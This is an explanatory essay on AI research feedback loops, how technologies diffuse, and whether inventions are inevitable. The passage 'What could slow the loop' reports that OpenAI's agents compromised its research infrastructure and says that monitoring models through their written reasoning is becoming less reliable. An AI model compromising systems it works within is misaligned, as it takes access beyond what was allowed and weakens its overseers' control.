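AI companies are already part of one such loop. Better models bring in more revenue from customers, which the companies spend on compute, the processing power used to train and run models. With more compute, they can train better models and serve more customers. Investors speed this up by paying for data centres years before the revenue arrives. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned combined capital spending of about $650 billion for the year, mostly for AI, compared with roughly $400 billion in 2025. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American AI laboratories, get about a third of the new compute.

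Falling prices attract more customers. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than that of any other transformative technology in history.

Computing capacity is growing very fast, but it is less clear that the growth rate is rising. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief*, found that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Steady growth of this kind is like compound interest at a very high but constant rate.

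Revenue looks more like an acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd estimated that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold early in 2026. But he also noted that OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, and that Anthropic's share of the total was rising.

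A shift in companies' shares of total revenue can produce such a pattern even if no company's growth speeds up. Suppose one company has 9 billion dollars in revenue and triples it every year, while another has 1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep up its old rate once it makes up most of the total, but it cannot do so for long. An industry with 50 billion dollars in revenue that grew 8-fold a year would exceed world output within four years.

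### AI systems that work on AI

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the other loop, which runs inside the laboratories. AI systems add to the research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and the larger workforce then builds better AI systems. This is the equation's closed loop, with AI supplying *R*.

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agent time for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. An agent here is a model that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing and testing a program. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent time a day, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

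These figures measure the inputs to research more than its results. An agent's workday may achieve much less than a person's, or much more. OpenAI also found that the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since it began counting in January 2025, but its compute had grown too. People still chose the research priorities, and they had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

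Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that by November agents were finishing 46 per cent of two- to four-hour research tasks on their own. They still failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running models efficiently.

By Anthropic's measure, its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research work in August, up from 1 per cent in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story. Claude worked alongside people on more than 90 per cent of the research but did no part of it fully autonomously.

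The slowest remaining step limits how much AI-written code can speed up research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, analysed what Anthropic's growing output of code implied for its research, and a commenter described the limiting case. If researchers spend half their time on coding and half on everything else, and every project needs both in fixed proportion, then making coding instant lets them finish at most twice as many projects. To speed up research further, AI has to take over some of the other work, such as deciding which experiments are worth running.

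The best outside evidence on results comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

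The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that, from released models alone, one could still argue for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, though he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Outsiders cannot use those models, so for now they have to trust METR's reading of them.

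Public data point the same way, though less strongly. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, which was higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Index points are not a natural unit like the number of transistors on a chip, so a faster rise in points does not directly imply that the growth rate of *A* is higher.

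AI is therefore very probably speeding up AI research, but the loop may not accelerate indefinitely. Most of this evidence would also fit a pace that doubles once and then stays there, and METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck covers only the next year.

### How much better software more research buys

Researchers who model this loop usually use *r*, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort behind it doubles. If *r* is above 1, AI systems that improve their own software get faster at improving it, even on a fixed stock of chips. If no work is duplicated, *r* equals 1/(1 − φ), so *r* is above 1 exactly when φ is above zero.

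In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated *r* with a middle guess of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho got about 0.8 when they examined the chess program Stockfish. The table converts these figures and those from Bloom and colleagues into φ.

| Field | Approximate φ | If research effort kept pace with technology, each doubling would multiply the growth rate by |
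|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| AI software, middle guess | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Stockfish | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| Whole US economy | −2.1 | 0.2 |

For AI software, the middle guess is barely above the threshold, and the range extends well to either side. The estimates come from years when people did the research. Compute was growing along with the number of researchers in those years, so nobody can cleanly separate the gains that came from better ideas from those that came from more experiments. Davidson and Houlden assumed that *r* falls as software nears the limits of what is possible. They still estimated that, once AI can do all the research, the chance of fitting more than three years' progress into under a year is about 60 per cent, and the chance of fitting in more than ten years' progress is about 20 per cent.

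### Two forecasts from November 2026

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He thinks it will then match or exceed the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said this was most of a decade away.

AI's progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind. In 2024, models could barely solve problems from school competitions. By autumn 2026, they had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous problems in the field, in 88 hours. Sceptics reply that AI proves theorems without asking deep questions or founding new areas of study. Patel thinks this matters much less in AI research, where laboratories mainly want changes that measurably make training cheaper or models better. Persistence and wide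 reading help a lot in finding such changes. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. He credits the AI researcher Sholto Douglas with the argument that researchers could have found it two years earlier, because many already knew its central idea.

The comparison is weak in one respect, because a computer can check a finished proof with little computation, but testing an idea about training means training a model, and an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Less than a year before, Patel had himself been sceptical of training on checkable tasks. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) took the laboratories' reliance on it as a sign that they were not close to a machine that learns as people do. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still accepts that current models lack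 basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, but he now argues that AI research may not need those abilities.

Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. He discussed the question with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in the episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026). Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He says they disagree mainly about whether software can improve itself through many orders of magnitude with a fixed amount of compute and a roughly fixed amount of real data. He does not think the evidence justifies much confidence that it can.

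According to the equation, fixed compute can turn explosive growth into slowing growth. Suppose research effort depends equally on AI labour and on compute for experiments, so that doubling the labour alone raises *R* only 1.41-fold. If φ is 0.2 and compute is fixed, each doubling of *A* then multiplies the growth rate by about 0.81 instead of 1.15. Patel's side can answer that better AI wastes fewer experiments and learns more from small ones, which has the same effect as adding compute. Both effects are real, but no published measurement establishes which is larger.

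Erdil's doubts are a reason to expect a longer wait, but not to ignore the possibility. A one-in-five chance within about two years is high for an event this large, and Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the world needs a plan for it.

### What could slow the loop

Some of the limits on AI progress are physical. Data centres need electricity, and the International Energy Agency estimated that they used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's supply. It expected this to more than double by 2030. Power stations, transformers, transmission lines and chip factories take years to build, however much a company offers to pay. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. A large training run can last for months, and researchers cannot shorten it much by thinking faster. Compute already limits progress, and OpenAI thinks compute may matter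 more as other bottlenecks ease.

Politics affects the same inputs. Local authorities decide whether a data centre may connect to the grid, and governments decide who may buy the best chips, through measures such as export controls. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. A government can tighten or relax such limits quickly, but a permit to build a power station does not speed up the delivery of its turbines.

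Finance depends partly on physical limits and politics, but mostly on what investors believe. Companies are building data centres in expectation of revenue they do not yet have. If lenders begin to doubt that this revenue will come, construction can slow even while chip factories are working normally. The software loop would then have to continue on the compute already installed, and Erdil doubts that it could.

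The laboratories can also slow themselves down. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects confidence in monitoring to become a growing bottleneck. Researchers check for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that models write out as they work, and Pachocki says this is becoming less reliable. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards.

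In an early example from the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for about two weeks after its agents compromised its research infrastructure. In August, it further restricted one of those models, Astra, because of the model's hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power allotted to Astra-class models in this kind of training fell by 59 per cent, but researchers moved other models onto the idle chips, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. The restriction slowed work on Astra but left most of the company's computing power available to continue the loop with other models.

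## How do technologies spread, and what slows or stops the spread?

A laboratory can speed up its own research without changing much elsewhere. Before a technology changes an economy, people have to hear of it, pay for it, learn to use it and often rearrange their work around it. This takes time, and some people never adopt the technology.

### Why adoption follows an S-shaped curve

The share of people who have adopted a successful technology usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, and then leveling off. Adoption is slow at first because few people own the product, so few others see it in use. It speeds up when there are many users to copy and still many people left to copy them. It levels off when nearly everyone who wants the product has it.

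In 1969, the marketing scholar Frank Bass turned this into an equation, which *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model* gives as:

(*dF/dt*)/(1 − *F*) = *p* + *qF*

*F* is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted. The left-hand side is the chance per year that someone who has not yet adopted will do so. People adopt at the rate *p* on their own initiative or because of advertising, and *q* measures how strongly they imitate those who already have the product.

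Suppose *p* is 0.03 and *q* is 0.38 a year, which are typical values for consumer products. At launch, people adopt at a rate of 3 per cent a year. Once a quarter have adopted, the rest adopt at 12.5 per cent a year. The number of new adopters per year peaks after ln(*q/p*)/(*p* + *q*) years, or about 6.2, when 46 per cent have the product. It then falls because fewer people remain to adopt, even though each of them is increasingly likely to do so.

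Suppose a government wants to limit the product's spread. It could weaken imitation by hiding the product, as some countries do by making shops keep cigarettes out of sight. Or it could reduce the number of possible adopters, for instance by letting only hospitals buy the product. The table compares the two policies in a market of one million people.

| Policy | Peak of new adoption | Adopters after 10 years | Eventual adopters |
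|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 years | 813,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Halve imitation (*q* = 0.19) | 8.4 years | 523,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Halve the number of possible adopters | 6.2 years | 406,000 | 500,000 |

Halving imitation delays the peak in new adoptions by about two years and raises the time until 90 per cent have adopted from 12 years to 19. Everyone in the market still adopts in the end, because *The Bass Model* defines the market as the people "all of whom will eventually adopt the product". In the model, weaker imitation therefore delays the spread without reducing the final number of adopters, which falls only if there are fewer possible adopters.

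In real markets, a fall in price can bring in buyers nobody counted at the start, and smugglers can supply people whom the law excludes. A delay can also limit how far a technology spreads if a better product arrives in the meantime.

### Why hybrid corn spread faster in Iowa than in Alabama

The Bass model describes the curve but doesn't explain why it is steeper in one place than in another. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the economist Zvi Griliches looked for the explanation in profit. Hybrid corn, which breeders make by crossing inbred lines, yields more than the varieties farmers grew before. Substantial commercial use began only in the early 1930s, according to *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960). Iowa farmers then increased its share of their corn land from about a tenth to more than nine tenths in roughly four years. Alabama farmers had barely begun planting it ten years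 later.

Griliches fitted logistic curves to the spread of hybrid corn in each state and in smaller crop-reporting districts, estimating when the spread began, how fast it went and where it levelled off. Some areas started late because nobody was yet selling suitable seed there. Breeders had to develop hybrids for each region, and Griliches explained the delays of both breeders and seed companies by how profitable each area was to enter. Companies went first to places where farmers grew a lot of corn close together.

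How fast farmers adopted hybrid seed, and how widely they eventually planted it, depended largely on what they stood to gain. If a hybrid raises the harvest by a fifth, a farmer who gets 50 bushels an acre gains 10 bushels an acre, while one who gets 15 gains only 3 and pays about as much for the seed.

Both profit and imitation influenced farmers' decisions to adopt hybrid seed corn. The sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross interviewed 259 farmers in two Iowa communities for a 1943 study. They found that many had first heard of the seed from salesmen but gave more weight to their neighbours' experience. A farmer who imitates a neighbour is also using the neighbour's results to judge whether the seed is profitable.

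A government that wants to contain a technology can influence both how fast it spreads and the ceiling on its adoption by changing how profitable it is, through taxes, subsidies or legal liability. Griliches later wrote that he had not been entirely happy with a curve in which adoption rises simply because time passes. He had tried an alternative in which the rate depended directly on profitability. The choice of curve matters for forecasting, because a ceiling that looks fixed halfway through adoption can move when the product improves or gets cheaper.

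### How long technologies take to reach other countries

Technology adoption varies far more between countries than between American states. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, and that newer technologies arrived sooner. *How do new technologies diffuse*, which covers 31 technologies and 139 countries, finds an average lag of 41 years and also finds that lags have shortened.

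These lags end when a technology first takes hold in a country, which may be long before most people there use it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) use data on 25 major technologies in 139 countries and find that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon technologies arrive, but falling further behind in how much people use them. They estimate that these two trends together account for 80 per cent of the divergence in income between rich and poor countries since 1820. The 80 per cent figure depends on their model of growth, though the distinction between arrival and use does not.

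The S-curve partly depends on what researchers count. The share of households with a telephone has to level off because it cannot exceed 100 per cent, but the number of calls per household can still be growing quickly when it does. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies no longer follow a logistic curve once the data include how intensively people use them. They also found that countries' levels of adoption converged by about 4 per cent a year, and three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones.

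### Where the spread feeds on itself

Some products become more useful as more people use them, which economists call a network effect. A telephone network with 10 subscribers has 45 possible pairs of callers, while one with 100 has 4,950. The effect makes a network hard to start, because the first subscriber has nobody to call, but it also discourages people from leaving once the network is large.

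In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) use this point to criticize a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Facebook or Instagram. Social networks start slowly because an empty one is of little use, whereas a chatbot is useful to its first user. By the same reasoning, people can give up a chatbot without losing touch with anyone.

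A learning curve describes how a product becomes cheaper to make as manufacturers gain experience. In 1936, the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 per cent every time the total number built doubled. The price of solar panels has fallen at a similar rate since the 1970s. Lower prices bring more sales, and more sales give manufacturers the experience to lower prices again. Governments can start this cycle by buying early, as Germany did from 2000 by guaranteeing high prices for solar electricity while panels were still expensive.

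Whether this loop accelerates depends on the buyers. With a 20 per cent learning rate, the price is proportional to *Q*^−0.32, where *Q* is the total number made so far. If every 1 per cent fall in price raises sales by *e* per cent, then:

*dQ/dt* = *k* × *Q*^(0.32*e*)

Here *k* is a constant. Total output grows at a steady percentage rate only if *e* is about 3.1. If buyers respond less strongly, sales keep rising but the growth rate falls. Falling costs therefore create positive feedback, but not necessarily runaway growth.

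### What slows the spread

Using a technology well often requires spending on other things first. American factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, yet in 1900 these motors provided less than 5 per cent of the power for factory machinery. Many owners had replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and laid out the floor to suit the work, which required new habits and often a new building. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank, Narayanan uses this history as a guide to how long AI may take to spread.

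Poorer countries face more basic obstacles. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weaknesses in electricity supply, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions. It suggests that developing countries should adapt cheap, task-specific AI to local languages and needs instead of trying to build frontier models.

Regulation can slow adoption by making people wait for approval, or limit it by restricting who may use a product. It can also hold back a technology that nearly everyone wants. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising have become obvious.

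AI doesn't face one of the usual obstacles to a technology's spread, the cost of getting access. To get on the internet in the 1990s, a household had to buy a computer and pay for a slow connection, so people learned about it gradually while prices came down. A new AI capability can appear overnight on phones people already own. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is why AI seems to be spreading so fast. People have to decide whether to adopt each new use as soon as they hear of it, even if they usually decide not to.

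### The argument that AI will spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to its social effects into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies build it into products, individuals learn to use them, and finally organisations and laws change. Each stage has its own speed limit. The last is the least predictable because it often requires many people to change together. A company can release a model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion" and that what matters is how many people use the model, for how long and for what.

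They conclude that governments have many opportunities to influence AI's effects after a model exists, and can worry less about how quickly capabilities improve. Their argument favors steering AI, and they explicitly reject technological determinism.

In 2025, almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024, though most doctors used AI for something, such as transcribing notes.

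The thinking models are a weaker example than they seem. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it included a switch that chose the thinking model automatically, and use rose sharply. For most users, the obstacle had been having to choose the model from a menu. OpenAI removed that obstacle in one release, but changing how a hospital diagnoses patients takes much more.

The argument also covers less than its title implies. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan granted in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. AI research is another exception, because only a few laboratories need to adopt AI for it to help build better AI, and their staff are already expert users. Kapoor and Narayanan don't think this self-improvement would remove the obstacles outside the laboratory, but they admit that they are more likely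 to be wrong if it happens.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first and still differ in kind from those of earlier technologies. That seems right, since how fast a technology spreads reveals little about how far it will eventually go. But if the effects do arrive gradually, people still have time to respond to them.

### Who used AI in 2026

The broadest figures come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the world figure at 15.1 per cent in the first half of 2025 and 17.8 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. The figure reached 18.8 per cent, or roughly a billion people, in the second quarter, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

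This measure doesn't account for how often people use AI, so someone who asked a chatbot for one recipe counts as much as someone who works with it all day. It also leaves out AI built into other software, such as office programs, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026).

Reaching a billion users within four years of ChatGPT's release is very fast compared with the average lag of four decades, but recent growth has been less dramatic. With the values from the earlier example and the whole working-age population as the market, the Bass model gives a share of 19 per cent after three and a half years, almost exactly Microsoft's figure for actual use. The model also implies that the share should now be rising by about 8 percentage points a year, whereas in the latest quarter it rose at an annual rate of about 4. Narayanan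 and Kapoor plausibly suggest that curious people tried chatbots early and those who remain are harder to win over. The comparison is rough, because the Bass model counts everyone who has ever adopted, while Microsoft's figure excludes people who have stopped.

AI use differs widely between countries. In the second quarter, more than 70 per cent of working-age people used AI in the United Arab Emirates, 64.3 per cent in Singapore, 33.0 per cent in the United States, which ranked 21st, and 24.7 per cent in Japan. In Thailand, 13.4 per cent did, according to RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026). The average was 28.8 per cent in the richer countries that Microsoft groups as the Global North and 16.2 per cent in the Global South, and the gap is widening.

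Much of that gap reflects lower internet use in the South. A better or cheaper model makes no difference to people without a connection. In the first quarter, about 90 per cent of people in the North used the internet, compared with 66 per cent in the South. Dividing AI use by internet use gives roughly 31 per cent of internet users in the North and 23 per cent in the South, so the North's lead shrinks from nearly 80 per cent to about 30 per cent.

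The share of South Koreans using AI rose from 30.7 per cent in the second half of 2025 to 40.6 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, and Microsoft attributes much of the growth in Asia to models that work better in local languages. The models' poor Korean was a barrier to diffusion, and developers lowered it by improving the models. This is evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that improvements in capability will not overcome the barriers to diffusion. Microsoft sells AI and has not isolated the effect of language from other causes, but its explanation is plausible. Better models can remove some barriers, but not others, such as missing cables or hospital procedures that need rewriting.

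### How deeply firms use it

Adoption figures are much higher for companies than for individuals. In July 2026, Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary announced that 87 per cent of the companies in the Nikkei 225 share index were using AI agents, as reported in クラウド Watch's *日経225企業の87％がAIエージェント活用、カギは「組織の再設計」* (2026). Only about a quarter of working-age Japanese used generative AI at all in the second quarter. Both figures can be true because a company with tens of thousands of employees can count as a user of agents when only one department has a project that uses them. Microsoft Japan called redesigning the organisation the key to success, and Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about the slowest stage.

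Spending is a better sign of how deeply firms use a technology than the share of firms using it, since companies rarely keep paying for something they do not use. In *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, Millward (2026) reports that the number of customers paying by use for Microsoft's Copilot assistant grew by more than 75 per cent in the quarter to September 2026. On GitHub, the company's code-sharing site, the use of credits for agents more than doubled. These growth rates come from the seller and are given without totals, so they do not show how large the business is.

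Software is the clearest case of deep integration. On GitHub, the monthly number of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project) associated with AI agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026, doubling about every two months. Total uploads of code in the first quarter of 2026 were 78 per cent higher than a year earlier. Programming has few of the usual obstacles to adoption, because programmers already have the skills and equipment, can test much of the result automatically, and in most cases don't need a regulator's approval.

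Other kinds of work have changed less. In a 2026 essay that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, the journalist Derek Thompson observed that American economic growth had so far been average and unemployment was below 5 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor's account therefore fits most of the economy in 2026, but not programming, where the spread has been extremely fast. Their prediction is most likely to fail in occupations that resemble programming, and most likely to hold where the work is physical, licensed or hard to check.

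### Whether diffusion decides national power

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that spreading a technology matters more to a country's power than inventing it. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which are useful across many industries. On his account, the countries that gained most from these technologies were those that used them most widely, which depended on training many ordinary engineers and linking universities with industry. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economic power by spreading machine-made, interchangeable parts through many industries. Japan excelled at consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, but American firms used computers more widely, and Japan did not overtake the United States.

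The 2026 figures are a poor test of Ding's theory. The United States has most of the world's AI compute but ranks 21st in use, so the gap between invention and diffusion is real. But Ding defines diffusion as productive use throughout the economy, which the figures for programming come closer to measuring than the share of people who use chatbots. He is most interested in comparing the United States and China, and Our World in Data warns that Microsoft's coverage of parts of China is limited. Shifts in national power also take decades, so figures from a single year cannot show them.

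If Ding is right, a government could slow the development of frontier models, train more people to use existing ones, and lose less power than talk of an AI race implies. Competition from rivals would still push it to adopt AI, but being first to build each new model would matter less. His theory is weakest where a country needs only a few users to gain a large advantage. An intelligence agency, for example, can use a model to find flaws in an enemy's computer systems even if no one else in the country adopts it.

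## Would the same inventions appear whatever people chose?

Taxes, laws and neighbours can change how far a technology spreads, but someone has to invent it first. If the same inventions would appear whatever people chose, a government could decide how to use them but could not choose which ones it would have to deal with.

The usual evidence for this view is that different people have made the same discovery independently at about the same time. Around 1611, Galileo, Thomas Harriot, Christoph Scheiner and Johannes Fabricius each noticed spots on the sun. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in a paper titled *Are Inventions Inevitable?* Ogburn's explanation was that inventions combine things that already exist. Every generation has clever people, but nobody can build a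 steamboat before there are steam engines, and once there are boats and steam engines, someone will very probably put them together.

The American sociologist Robert Merton went further. In 1961 he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. A scientist who learns that someone else has published the same result usually drops the project, so many second discoveries never happen. They do happen when the first discoverer doesn't publish. Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century chemist and physicist, left many results unpublished, and others later found them independently. The theory of multiple discovery is itself an example of the pattern, which lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all pointed out over the previous century and a half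 (Merton, 1963).

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply the idea to AI in *The future of AI is already written*. They wrote the essay for their automation start-up, Mechanize, and end it by urging readers to hasten the automation of all work. They argue that people discover, rather than design, the "tech tree", the order in which technologies depend on one another. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could make aluminium by passing a current through its oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Bell and Gray filed for the telephone on the same day, and the patent office recorded Bell's papers fifth and Gray's thirty-ninth. Barnett and colleagues conclude that humanity will develop roughly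 the same technologies, in the same order and the same way, "regardless of what choices we make now".

That conclusion covers what people invent, when they invent it and what form it takes. The evidence is much better for what people invent than for the timing or the form.

### How common multiple discovery is

A list of simultaneous discoveries cannot show how often they happen, because it leaves out discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to count both. In a 1966 survey of nearly 2,000 scientists, 1.2 per cent reported that someone had beaten them to the result they were working on, which implies about 2.5 per cent over a whole project. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, deposit their models in a shared databank before they publish, so the databank also records the teams that come second. The figure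 there was 2.9 per cent. American patent disputes suggest a far lower rate, about 0.02 per cent of patents.

Suppose the original discoverer gives up, and each year there is a 2 to 3 per cent chance that someone else publishes the idea. The chance that nobody has published it after twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent (0.97^20 to 0.98^20). But more researchers work on questions they know to be important. The most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If this raises the yearly chance to 10 per cent, the chance of a twenty-year wait drops to 12 per cent.

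In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter, who writes about the history of engineering, looked only at major inventions. Of about 190 that appeared between 1800 and 1970, 105 were attempted by more than one inventor or group, and 72 had more than one success or near-success. The count of 105 is generous. For instance, it includes the transistor because Julius Lilienfeld patented a similar idea in 1926, although he almost certainly could not have made one work then. But even the 72 are 38 per cent of the total, far above the rate for ordinary papers.

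Clancy compares knowledge to a tree with a sturdy trunk and haphazard twigs, which fits both sets of numbers. Many major inventions would probably have appeared without the people who get the credit. This is less likely for work whose importance nobody recognises in advance, since few people are looking for it.

### What a coincidence can prove

A near-tie between two inventors shows that the parts, the knowledge and the demand for a step were all in place. It does not show that the earlier steps had to happen, or that every later one will. Bell and Gray both came to the telephone while trying to send several telegraph messages down one wire. They drew on the same decades of telegraph engineering and hoped to sell to the same companies. Gray could have introduced the telephone if Bell had not, but it is much less likely that anyone would have filed for one in 1876 if there had been no telegraph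 industry.

Barnett and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for GPT-4, released in 2023, became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022. Dafoe similarly argues, in his interview with 80,000 Hours, that the basic insights behind neural networks came long before computers were cheap enough to exploit them. Once computing is very cheap, he says, any doctoral student can experiment, so somebody will soon find whatever is missing, and the breakthrough therefore has to fall within a fairly narrow window.

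This argument is convincing if we take the price of computing as given, but that price depended on what people had bought earlier. Video game players paid for the development of graphics chips, which turned out to suit neural networks. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that convinced many researchers that neural networks worked, was trained on two gaming graphics cards. If fewer people had wanted realistic video games, neural networks like it would probably have become practical later.

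Wars provide a rough test of whether people with the same knowledge go on to make the same discoveries. Clancy describes how the First World War split scientists into two camps with little access to each other's journals. The share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent, and the titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike every year until the war ended. If existing knowledge alone determined what came next, the two camps would have continued to work on similar things. War work explains some of the divergence, but the Cold War had a similar effect on pure mathematics. When it ended, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for 20 years to a Soviet colleague and found that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

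### Inventions that came late

Ogburn and Thomas also counted loosely, pairing discoveries made decades apart. They paired Immanuel Kant, who proposed in 1755 that the solar system formed from a cloud of matter, with Pierre-Simon Laplace, who proposed it in 1796, and Gregor Mendel's 1865 work on heredity with that of the botanists who rediscovered it in 1900. These pairs show that a second person eventually reached the same idea, but not that ideas appear at predictable times.

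Some inventions came much later than they could have. One example is the hourglass, which is included in a "historical tech tree" of more than 1,550 technologies that its maker describes in the magazine Asterisk. People in the Middle East were blowing glass about 2,000 years ago, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after the first mechanical clocks.

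Potter tried to measure such waits by asking the AI model Claude when each major invention had first become possible. Of the 166 inventions in his results, which the blog (Roughly) Daily reproduces, 107 appeared within 50 years of the earliest plausible date, but 30 came more than a century late and eight more than a thousand years late. Nearly all the long waits ended before 1900. All 60 inventions made after that date appeared within 50 years of when Claude estimated they had become straightforward. Potter admits that these dates are an AI's guesses, but the trend is plausible because far more people now look for inventions and they hear about new materials sooner. Barnett and colleagues' claim that inventions quickly follow their prerequisites is therefore more accurate for the twentieth century than for the rest of history.

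To be ripe, an invention needs a market as well as being technically possible, according to Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*. Medieval smiths could perhaps have made barbed wire, but there was little use for it until ranchers wanted to fence enormous areas of grazing land. Such demand depends on property law, prices and taste, which people can change. Every list of inventions, including Potter's, also leaves out those nobody has made yet, because nobody knows what they are.

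### Aztecs and Spaniards

Two inventors might think alike just because they had the same training, so Barnett and colleagues also compare societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than 10,000 years, so neither could have copied the other. Yet both irrigated and terraced their fields, laid out cities on grids, used currency and the number zero, and lived under a monarch with nobles and tax officials. This is good evidence that large farming societies tend to find similar answers to similar problems.

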